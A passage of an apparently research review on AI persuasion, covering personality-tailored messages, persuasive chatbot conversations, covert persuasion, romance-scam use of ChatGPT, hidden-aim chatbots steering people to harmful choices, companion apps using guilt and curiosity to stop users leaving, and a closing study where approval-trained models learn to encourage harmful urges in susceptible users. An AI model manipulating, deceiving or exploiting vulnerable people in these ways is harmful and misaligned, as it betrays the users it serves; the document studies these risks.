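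Hackenburg and Margetts ran the more relevant test for a campaign with an ordinary voter database. Their result also makes it harder to assume that a model would be much more persuasive if it knew how extraverted someone was, since extraversion predicts a person's view of NATO less well than their party does. But personality might affect which tone a reader likes even when it doesn't affect which argument they accept, and this experiment did not test that.

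A fair comparison of the two kinds of profile would include both in one study, as *AI meets politics* (2026) does. It examines AI-written political messages targeted by political orientation, age or personality traits in 15 countries. Experiments differ widely in design, and a review article, *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, proposes classifying them by the personal information they use, the complexity of the tailoring and how the message reaches people.

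### When one message suits everyone

Tailoring can change a message's content as well as its tone, and this may explain some of the inconsistent results. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) found an example in their own materials for *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, where GPT-4 had written smartwatch adverts for Chinese readers high or low in openness. The advert for readers low in openness described health data, calls and payments. The one for readers high in openness called the watch "a timepiece of art" and said little about what it did. Readers overall preferred the practical advert, presumably because people buy smartwatches for their functions.

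In that first study, 189 people compared pairs of messages about smartwatches and flu vaccination on a bipolar scale. Matching worked for only one of the four pairs, the vaccine messages tailored to conscientiousness. For a second study with 219 people, the researchers required both messages in a pair to mention the same basic features, so that only the style could vary. The ratings of people in the upper and lower halves of a trait then differed by 0.32 to 0.45 standard deviations in every comparison except the smartwatch messages for conscientiousness, where the effect was in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

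This makes sense, since a weak argument will not persuade people just because its style suits them. The evidence could be more direct, however, because Xu and colleagues recruited the two samples separately and did not randomly assign people to the fixed or unfixed messages. The one effect in the first study (0.64 to 0.72) was also larger than any in the second. Fixing the content seems to make the effect of matching more consistent, but these results don't show that it makes the effect stronger.

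The third study extended the method to six pairs of messages on five topics, with 210 people. Matching had a significant effect on 16 of the 18 ratings (three per pair). But on 13 of the 18, participants also preferred one message on average, regardless of their personality. People preferred an extraverted message for a music festival, an agreeable one for disaster relief and an imaginative one for a photography workshop. Xu and colleagues call these preferences *topic stereotypes*.

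A topic stereotype can make tailoring counterproductive even when the matching effect is real. Across the whole sample, participants preferred the extraverted festival message by 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations. The largest gap between the upper and lower halves on any trait in the study was 0.68. The lower half's preference was about half of that gap below the average, so even the less extraverted participants must have preferred the extraverted message overall, though by less than the more extraverted ones.

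The same reasoning works for one person. Suppose preference for the extraverted message depends on a general preference, $b$, and a matching effect, $m$, multiplied by the reader's extraversion score, $t$:

$$\text{preference} = b + mt$$

As an illustration, take 0.7 for $b$, as with the festival, and 0.29 for $m$, as with the iPhone adverts in Study 1b. For Mara, with an extraversion score of −1.5, this gives

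$$0.7 + 0.29 \times (-1.5) \approx 0.27$$

The result is above zero, so Mara would still prefer the message written for extraverts. Only people who score below −2.4 would prefer the one written for introverts, and if scores follow a bell curve, that is fewer than one person in a hundred. A sender who knew Mara's exact score and tailored the message to it would do worse than one who sent everyone the message for extraverts.

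Microtargeting of any kind is useful only if different people respond best to different messages. Hackenburg and Margetts cite political research in which persuasive messages affected people in broadly similar ways regardless of demographic traits. They also cite work by Tappin and colleagues, who found an advantage for targeting by demographic and political characteristics, but only on some issues.

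In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) showed each of 400 American participants a one-line phone advert tailored to openness or neuroticism. People high in openness rated GPT-3.5's openness advert at 4.14 out of 5, while other people gave it 3.71. Both groups saw the same advert, and people high in openness may be more enthusiastic about new phones whatever the wording, so matching may explain only part of the difference. A better test would check whether the same people liked the openness advert more than one tailored to a different trait.

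Adverts tailored to neuroticism had no such advantage. Readers high in that trait rated GPT-3.5's version 3.84, while other readers rated it 4.00. Their stated intention to buy was also lower, at 3.77 against 4.15, but neither difference was significant. Meguellati and colleagues suggest that anxious people may become more cautious when an advert touches on their worries. If that is right, a message tailored to Mara's anxiety might make her more wary.

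In their second study, newer models, including GPT-5, produced untailored phone adverts using general techniques such as citing experts or showing that a product is popular. When 800 people chose between these adverts and human-made ones, 59.1% picked the AI version. The comparison is limited because the adverts also had different pictures and the researchers chose which AI advert to use. It still illustrates a problem for predictions about better models, because a more capable model will probably write better tailored messages but will also write better generic ones, and the advantage of using a profile depends on the difference between them.

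### Ratings, attitudes and behaviour

These experiments measured three things, and reports often use "persuasive" for all of them. A *rating* records what someone thinks of a message. An *attitude* is what they think of its subject after reading it, which researchers can compare with the views of people who did not read it. *Behaviour* is what they do, such as buying something. Someone could rate a gym advert as very persuasive without changing their view of gyms or joining one.

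| Study | Profile | Messages compared | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, 2017 | Extraversion or openness, guessed from a like | Matched and mismatched; tailored and standard in the third experiment | Behaviour: clicks, purchases, installations |
| Matz's 2024 team | Mostly Big Five scores from a questionnaire | Matched and mismatched; tailored and generic in the last study | Ratings, and what people said they would pay or donate |
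| Simchon and colleagues | Openness | Better and worse matches | Ratings |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographic and political facts | Matched, generic, mismatched and none | Attitudes |
| Meguellati and colleagues, first study | Openness or neuroticism | The same advert, seen by people with and without the trait | Ratings and stated intentions |
| Xu and colleagues | Four of the Big Five | Matched and mismatched | Ratings, and people's own reports of changed attitudes and intentions |

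Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured behaviour by giving participants a ten-cent bonus to keep or divide among six cancer charities. Each charity had a short appeal in the style of a social media post, written by a person or by GPT-4.5. Two appeals were generic, two were matched to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and two were matched to somebody else's. Like Hackenburg and Margetts, the researchers did not use personality scores.

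In the first study, with 658 people, matched appeals raised no more money than generic ones, while mismatched appeals raised less. The second study, with 642 people, found nearly the reverse. Matched appeals received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic appeals and 11.0% for mismatched ones. The gain from matching was worth about a quarter of a cent per appeal.

Matching helped only in the second study. Better AI writing can't explain this, because GPT-4.5's appeals were the same in both studies. The human-written appeals changed. In the second study, ordinary Americans, who could win $10 for raising the most money, wrote the matched appeals for people who shared their demographic profile. This may have made those appeals more convincing, although the researchers found no significant difference between human and AI writers in how much matching helped.

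The mismatches were also severe. An older, right-leaning, religious man would get an appeal written for a young, left-leaning, non-religious woman. A real campaign that got one of these facts wrong would usually get some of the others right, so the mistake would probably make its message less persuasive by a smaller amount.

In the second study, matching and mismatching affected ratings and donations differently. Readers gave GPT-4.5's matched appeals an average of 4.93 out of 7, its generic appeals 4.94 and its mismatched ones 4.55, so matching did not improve ratings and mismatching lowered them. Matching slightly increased donations, which the researchers averaged over human and AI writers, and mismatching barely reduced them.

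Ratings are still informative. In Caffier and colleagues' two studies, people's ratings of an appeal correlated with their donations at 0.34 and 0.38. Simchon and colleagues defend their use of ratings by citing an earlier analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between rated persuasiveness and attitudes or intentions. With correlations of that size, a message can easily outperform the alternatives on one measure but not on another.

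Simchon and colleagues estimate that removing a typical mismatch between an advert and the reader's personality would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000, and note that fractions of a percentage point can decide an election. But their calculation counts people as persuaded if they rate an advert above the midpoint of a five-point scale. Many of these people may already have agreed with the advert, and the researchers did not ask whether it changed how they would vote.

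## Conversations that adapt to the person

The writer of a letter or an advert has to guess what the reader thinks. Suppose the campaigner for Sunday opening writes to Mara, who opposes it. The letter might explain at length how convenient Sundays are, when her objection is that the library should fix its heating first. Even without any of her trait scores, a chatbot can ask her why she objects. Once she mentions the heating, it can compare the cost of fixing it with the cost of Sunday opening and ask whether anything else bothers her.

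A chatbot can also start with stored information about Mara, such as her age, politics or personality. To find out whether that information makes it more persuasive, researchers have to compare it with a chatbot that adapts only to what she says. Several of the best-known results come from other comparisons. (Chatbots can also adapt to mood or, as in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), to signals from the user's body.)

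### Conversation compared with a single message

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Most participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds, while some read a 200-word message from a model instead. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points further than its 200-word message did, or 41% more. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%.

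Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no such advantage. They ran two American experiments with about 1,800 people each, one on immigration and one on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing opinion in one of four ways: a single generic message, a single message tailored to personal details, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview", which uses questions to help people find their own reasons to change. The first three had about the same effect and the interview was often the weakest, although the researchers had expected each method to be more persuasive than the one before it. Typical effects were 2.5 to 4 points, and the experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 1.5 points between the methods.

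The two teams used different models, countries and issues, any of which could explain the disagreement. Argyle and colleagues' conversations also lasted only a few minutes at most. Their weakest method, in which the model interviewed people without offering new facts or arguments, is perhaps the best clue. It should do badly if conversation persuades mainly by letting the model give more information.

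### The debate experiment and its correction

The most quoted result in favour of tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paired 900 Americans with either another participant or GPT-4 for a ten-minute debate on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued for a randomly assigned side. In half the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these facts to choose persuasive arguments.

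Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The researchers then compared the odds of higher agreement with the opponent's side. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance is odds of 1. GPT-4 with the six facts raised the odds by 81.2% compared with a human opponent who had no facts. For someone who would otherwise have had an even chance of reaching a given level of agreement, that gives

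$$\frac{1 \times 1.812}{1 + 1.812} \approx 64\%$$

The 81% rise in odds is a gain of 14 percentage points. The gain depends on the person's starting chance, and the same rise in odds would turn a 20% chance into about 31%.

| Opponent | Change in odds, compared with a human without facts | 95% interval | An even chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human with six facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 46% |
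| GPT-4 without facts | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 55% |
| GPT-4 with six facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | 64% |

The value of the facts is the difference between the last two rows. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.04, and concluded that tailored GPT-4 strongly outperformed the untailored version. In September 2026 they published an *Author Correction* because the calculation had used the wrong reference group. The right one gave a p-value of 0.07. The estimated advantage is a 48.7% rise in the odds, but the interval runs from a 2.9% fall to a 127.6% rise. They now write that this comparison alone cannot establish that personalisation helped.

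A shift from 0.04 to 0.07 is a small change in the evidence, and a sizeable benefit remains possible. But the 81.2% combines the effect of the facts with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4, so it doesn't measure the effect of tailoring alone.

The debate format may also have affected the result. People who argue for a side often come to believe it, and in every condition except tailored GPT-4, participants tended to move toward the side they had argued for. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage. Salvi and colleagues found no clear difference in style between its tailored and untailored arguments, and they suspect that the facts changed which arguments it chose. None of the six facts was psychological. They think that personality traits would probably make tailoring more effective, but they did not test this.

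### Three ways to personalise a conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments provide a much more precise estimate. Their simplest method of personalising added the participant's opinion score and written explanation of it to the model's instructions. In another, the researchers fine-tuned models on earlier conversations together with that information and nine demographic and political facts. The most elaborate used a *reward model*, a second model trained on past conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. It used all the personal information to pick the best of 12 or 20 possible replies.

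On average, personalising moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The gain was similar for each method and never exceeded one point, far less than the gain from other changes to the model.

| Change | Extra movement in opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalising, averaged over the three methods | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
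| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| A reward model without personal data, used with two open-weight Llama models | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be about the same size and differed in their *post-training*, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Post-training matters for misuse because people outside the big companies can do some of it. Using a reward model raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, the same as the older GPT-4o's. Someone with an open-weight model, suitable data and modest hardware could therefore build an effective persuader without a profile of anyone.

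The gain may be small partly because the untailored conversations were already personal. A participant who opposes a tax because of a family business can say so in the first reply, and the model can respond to that even if it hasn't read the explanation beforehand. This can't be the whole reason, because Argyle and colleagues' tailored message involved no conversation and also gave no clear advantage. Their experiments would probably have missed a gain as small as 0.43 points, so the two results are compatible.

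### More facts, more persuasion

In the 2025 experiments, the model was most persuasive when instructed to provide plenty of facts and evidence. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than a simple instruction to be persuasive, and so did deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens and invites people to talk about their own experience. The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation and estimated that each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points of extra persuasion.

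Many of the claims were false. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But false claims did not seem to aid persuasion. When the researchers told one Llama model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims may have been a side effect of producing so many claims so quickly.

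Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this explanation against skilled people. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included ordinary survey workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters and 8.2 points further than the survey workers.

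The researchers then invited 43 debaters back and coached them for about eight hours with the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could see how much each of their old conversations had changed the other person's mind, and what the AI would have written in their place. They trailed the AI conversations in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and by 4.1 points afterwards.

The lead disappeared only when the researchers also slowed the AI down. Normally it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When held to roughly human length and speed, the AI did as well as the coached debaters, with an interval from 1.7 points worse to 1.6 points better. It would probably have kept a small lead over debaters who had not been coached, but the researchers did not compare those two groups directly.

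The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. But this figure describes group averages, and the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims all at once. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested the role of facts more directly, in conversations where AI argued against people's conspiracy beliefs. Taking out the facts clearly weakened the effect, while presenting the conversation as a debate or announcing that the AI would try to persuade people did not. Of the people who began above the midpoint of the belief scale, 16.5% ended below it after the standard conversation, compared with 5.7% after the one without facts.

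These experiments give good reason to worry about AI persuasion in general, but little reason to worry about psychological profiles in particular. The 2026 team used the same basic strategy with everyone and did not test a profile. The models adapted in the ordinary sense that they answered what people wrote. The slowed-down AI could also do that, over almost the same number of turns, but it was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted version, so the difference must come from something other than the chance to reply.

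A large supply of facts may even partly replace a profile. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that someone who hears more claims is more likely to hear one that matters to them. A campaigner who has Mara's profile might guess that she would like a quiet Sunday reading room. A chatbot that lists the heating costs, the staff rota, the children's programme and the quiet room will make the same argument without knowing anything about her.

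### Opinions and actions

Facts may matter less when the aim is to make someone act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. Instructing the model to provide facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions. It was the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points.

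In both experiments, the methods that changed opinions most were not reliably the ones that produced the most signatures. But with only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, a moderate link between the two effects could easily have gone unnoticed. Opinions changed most among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased most among people who did.

Nearly all the evidence on tailored conversations concerns opinions, so it can't rule out that tailoring helps more when the goal is to change actions. The expert comparison did include a real action, giving part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus, compared with 6.6% for professional canvassers. The AI persuaded people with facts about what a donation achieves, and the comparison again didn't test the use of a psychological profile.

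### Chatbots that resemble the user

A chatbot can also copy the user's personality. It then uses the reader profile as its writer profile, so Mara would talk to a chatbot that sounds like her. Research on human relationships gives some reason to expect this to work, since people tend to like those who resemble them.

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, tested the idea with 1,000 people in the UK. Each person spent three to five minutes talking with a version of GPT-5 about a topic such as space exploration or taxes on the rich. The researchers had set the model to be either extraverted or introverted, and to argue either for or against. The researchers also measured participants' extraversion, using the same questionnaire that produced Mara's scores.

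Matching the user's personality did not make the chatbot more persuasive. The extraverted and introverted versions changed opinions by almost exactly the same amount, whatever the participant's extraversion. Introverts even rated the introverted chatbot as less competent, less trustworthy and less warm than extraverts did, perhaps because two quiet speakers find it hard to keep a conversation going. The imitation was also extreme. The introverted version's questionnaire answers gave it a score of about −2.5 relative to Soto and John's internet sample, so even Mara would have found it unusually reserved.

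Agreement on the topic mattered more. People rated a chatbot that shared their opinion as more trustworthy and persuasive, but they changed their minds more after talking to one that disagreed, which is a problem for anyone who relies on ratings to measure persuasion. Part of that difference may be statistical, because people who give a strong opinion often give a milder one when asked again. This looks like movement toward a chatbot that disagrees and away from one that agrees. The experiment had no control group, so it can't show how much of the change the chatbot caused.

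Stored information might take longer than five minutes to have an effect. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. One group's chatbot had a summary of their earlier conversations, another's had a description based on a long survey of psychological scales, life events and hobbies, and a third's had neither.

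People in the first two groups clearly noticed the personalisation, but they did not feel closer to the chatbot and were no more likely to accept impossible suggestions from it. On the first day they were less willing to follow its advice than people with the ordinary chatbot. The chatbot with a memory had no stored information yet, so its instructions on how to personalise may have put people off. Feelings of closeness grew over the five days in all three groups, which suggests that repeated contact mattered more than a profile.

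Memory may still help a misuser collect information. The number of personal details people revealed grew faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but this result was exploratory and the difference in the overall average was not quite significant. The chatbots gave advice and did not try to persuade people of a particular view, so the study provides little evidence about how well a persistent persuader would do.

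### From paid participants to ordinary users

Most of these experiments paid people to take part in a conversation that they might otherwise have ignored. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion within ordinary chatbot use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group's chatbot secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group had an ordinary chatbot. The third also had an ordinary chatbot, followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

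Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. The same people might well have changed their minds if they had discussed the policy at length, but a chatbot may get few chances to persuade them if it waits for economic policy to come up.

A simple calculation helps to reconcile the two figures. If only one person in twenty would agree to an open conversation outside a paid study, and the rest were unaffected, the average change across everyone would be

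$$0.05 \times 21 \approx 1 \text{ point}$$

The one-in-twenty figure is invented, and people who volunteer for a political argument may be easier or harder to persuade than paid participants. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, make the same distinction between receiving a message and accepting it, and argue that comparisons with ordinary campaigning should account for both.

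Researchers disagree about how much danger remains. The more worried can point to the results against expert persuaders, the petition signatures and the donations. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign adverts. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes American trials in which about six minutes of conversation with an AI moved support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale.

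Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in their expert comparison in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 but was still detectable, while the human persuaders' effect was not. The researchers also measured donations again after about four and a half months and no longer detected an effect from AI.

The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists real cases of use: state-linked groups that built false identities to get hired as IT workers, extremists who used AI to expand recruitment, and influence operations that produced material in many languages. The institute acknowledges that these cases don't show how effective the influence was.

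The sceptics' best evidence is the eight-week experiment, which is the closest of these studies to everyday use. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a superhuman persuader, the effects should be visible by now, but finds no evidence of them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most experiments force exposure and don't account for whether people see AI outreach as legitimate. A voter who resents a campaign's chatbot can close the window, and may think less of the campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this, noting that their participants typically spent 14 minutes in conversation, which would be hard to achieve outside a paid survey.

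The sceptical case is strong for mass political persuasion by chatbot, but Tadepalli's argument from missing evidence is weaker support for it than the experiment, because successful covert persuasion would be hard to detect, as it was in the Zurich experiment. The sceptics' main point also applies poorly to fraud. Someone in a months-long online romance already wants to talk, so the fraudster doesn't have to win their attention. None of the experiments discussed here measured persuasion in such a relationship.

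### Why studies of tailoring disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers compare tailored messages with different things. Salvi and colleagues' 81.2% figure comes from comparing tailored GPT-4 with a human. Most of the positive results in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, published by Matz's team in 2024, come from comparing matched messages with mismatched ones. The 0.43-point figure in the 2025 experiments comes from comparing personalised models with ordinary ones. Only this last comparison comes close to measuring what a sender would gain by using a profile.

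Sample size also matters when the true effect is small. As an illustration, suppose that people's opinions after a conversation vary by 15 points around what their earlier opinions would predict. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points, a study would need about

$$\frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 15^2}{0.43^2} \approx 19{,}000$$

people in each group. Salvi and colleagues had 150 debates for each type of opponent. A study of that size will usually miss a gain this small. If it does find a significant result, the estimate will probably be much too large, because only an overestimate could have passed the test.

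Studies also differ in what the model knew and what the researchers measured. Age and party are not substitutes for personality, and Argyle and colleagues leave open whether some hard-to-obtain fact about a person would help more than the details they used. Eder and colleagues did use personality, but they changed how the chatbot spoke and did not tailor its arguments to the listener. A profile might also affect ratings but not opinions, or actions but not ratings, as may have happened in Caffier and colleagues' second study.

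Message length may explain more than any of these. In Salvi and colleagues' study, GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences per stage, so it had room for few arguments, and six facts about the opponent could help it choose them. A model that writes 294 words per message has less need to choose, because it can include an argument for nearly everybody. If this is right, a profile should make more difference in a text message or a one-line advert than in a long conversation. None of these studies tested this directly by varying both the profile and the length in the same experiment.

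## Targeting emotional states and mental illness

Mara will probably be about as anxious by temperament next year as she is today, so a record of her trait scores stays useful. But someone who wanted to exploit her might have more success targeting her when she is vulnerable, such as in the week after a funeral or during a spell of depression.

### How states and conditions differ from traits

| | Trait, such as neuroticism | Passing state, such as fear | Condition, such as depression |
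|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | Years, with slow change | Minutes to days | At least two weeks under the usual diagnostic criteria, and often months |
| How a sender might detect it | A questionnaire or a large number of old posts | What the person has just written, or signals from the body | The person's own account, or an unreliable guess from their wording |
| How it might lower defences | Some appeals affect the person more strongly than most people | The person acts before checking | The person's low opinion of themselves makes a harmful suggestion seem reasonable |

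The categories overlap. Grief can last for months, some people are lonely for years, and someone high in neuroticism is frightened more often than most people.

Loneliness may lower defences in another way, because a lonely person values the conversation itself and risks losing that company by doubting the other party. *Guardians of Trust* (Baidal, Derner and Oliver, 2025) lists manipulation among the risks of using language models for mental health because the users are often vulnerable, but it presents no new data on this. The opposite effect is also possible, since anxiety can make people more wary, and someone with depression may not have the energy to answer a message, let alone open an investment account.

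### How fraudsters choose lonely people

Romance-baiting is a well-documented form of emotional targeting in which criminals build a friendship or romance by text over several weeks, then steer the victim into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 insiders for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Many of the insiders had been trafficked into the work. The insiders described screening targets for money and signs of susceptibility, such as loneliness, eagerness for connection and a lack of scepticism. They dropped people who kept raising doubts or seldom replied.

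This is selection rather than tailoring. Even a generic script will succeed more often if the sender uses it only on people who are likely to believe it. The fraudsters also didn't need to infer loneliness from word choice, because they could ask about someone's family and daily routine. Psychological profiles may still play some part, since one trafficking victim recalled training on how to give targets "emotional value" and on the Enneagram, a popular system of personality types.

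All 34 insiders interviewed after the researchers began asking about AI said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. None reported a model running the whole trust-building stage alone.

Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers exchange messages with two partners for a week, without telling them that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). The human partners had only six hours of training, and the two partners recommended different apps. The researchers excluded people in severe distress, so the result does not show whether lonely or ill people comply more readily.

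### Harmful choices in a controlled experiment

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether a chatbot with a hidden aim could move people towards bad decisions. Each of 233 participants considered three imaginary situations, either financial, such as buying a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as dealing with criticism at work. Each had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product that might not exist or coping through self-blame. Participants rated the options, talked with a chatbot for at least ten turns and rated them again.

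The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version tried to help the user. The second had a hidden instruction to promote one of the harmful options. The third had the same instruction and a list of manipulation tactics from psychological research.

| Decision | Chatbot | Shifts to a harmful option | Shifts towards the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
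| Financial | Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Financial | Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% |

These are shares of decisions, not people, and the harmful shifts include moves from one harmful option to another. The paper's abstract gives different figures for two of the financial results, 62.3% for the hidden aim and 35.8% for the neutral version. With those figures, the gap would be 26.5 percentage points instead of 33, which is still large.

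The list of tactics made little difference to people's choices. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results in experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers told it to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common tactics. The two versions did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's views on policy, but the version told to use the tactics was more effective on some measures in finance and health.

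Sabour and colleagues' study is weak evidence about vulnerable people, because they excluded anyone with a current physical or mental illness. Participants also made choices for an imaginary user, with none of their own money or relationships at stake. Someone in real distress might be easier to mislead, or might pay closer attention because the decision mattered.

In the study, people with lower self-esteem made more harmful shifts in financial decisions. Self-esteem was one of many characteristics tested, so the result (p = 0.03) could be due to chance. The statistical model also estimated a single effect of self-esteem across all three chatbots, including the neutral one. The result therefore cannot distinguish a particular vulnerability to manipulation from a general tendency to change one's mind for the worse after talking to any of the chatbots.

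Nor did the experiment test tailoring. All three chatbots, including the neutral one, had the participant's Big Five scores.

### Adapting to signals from the body

*Sensed but Not Told* tests whether a chatbot becomes more persuasive when it receives signals from the listener's body. The 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets that recorded heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against one of their everyday opinions. In two of the conversations, the model received measures of how much these signals had varied during the person's last turn. Participants learned only halfway through the session that the model could receive this data.

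During the hidden stage, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. These ratings measure what people thought of the chatbot.

Their opinions changed less. Across all four conversations, including those after the disclosure, the signals were associated with opinions moving 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side on a seven-point scale. The 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect could be very small. People moved at least one point towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without. One participant thought the chatbot's points were quite valid but kept the same opinion.

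The experiment can't show that the chatbot read people's emotions. A faster heartbeat can mean fear, excitement or irritation. Whenever the researchers supplied the signals, they also told the model to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and they removed both together. With both in place, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, which may have been enough to make it seem more persuasive. A useful further test would give the model another person's heart rate. If that worked equally well, the signals would be changing the chatbot's style without giving it useful information about the listener.

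### Companion chatbots and the moment of leaving

Companion apps offer an artificial friend or partner, and many earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with each app's chatbot and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app.

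Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon or claimed that the chatbot would suffer alone, while others hinted that the user would miss something. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never used emotional pressure. The replies came from real products, but the audit can't establish whether the companies intended them or whether the models had learned melodrama from fiction and role-play.

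In one follow-up experiment, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a purpose-built chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a polite farewell or a manipulative one.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
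| A hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

The hint worked mainly by making people curious. Anger also led people to send more messages, often to scold the chatbot. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why they stayed, though guilt may only matter in relationships longer than 15 minutes. In about three quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person clearly said again that they wanted to leave.

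An extra minute or so is a small harm, and the participants were ordinary adults, not chosen for being lonely or ill. Another experiment, in which people read one of these exchanges and said how they would react, had a more worrying result. The plea not to leave made them more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. The hint had neither effect, though they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. A company that kept whichever replies held users longest without driving them away would therefore tend to keep the hint.

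None of this needs a psychological profile. The apps applied pressure after four exchanges, when they had almost no information about the user. They exploited the awkwardness of saying goodbye, which most people feel to some degree.

### Models trained to win approval

A chatbot might also learn to treat susceptible people differently without anyone asking it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on approval from simulated users, much as a company might train on thumbs-up ratings. In one setting, users told the chatbot about a harmful urge, such as drug use. Most approved of sound advice, but a few approved when the chatbot encouraged the urge.

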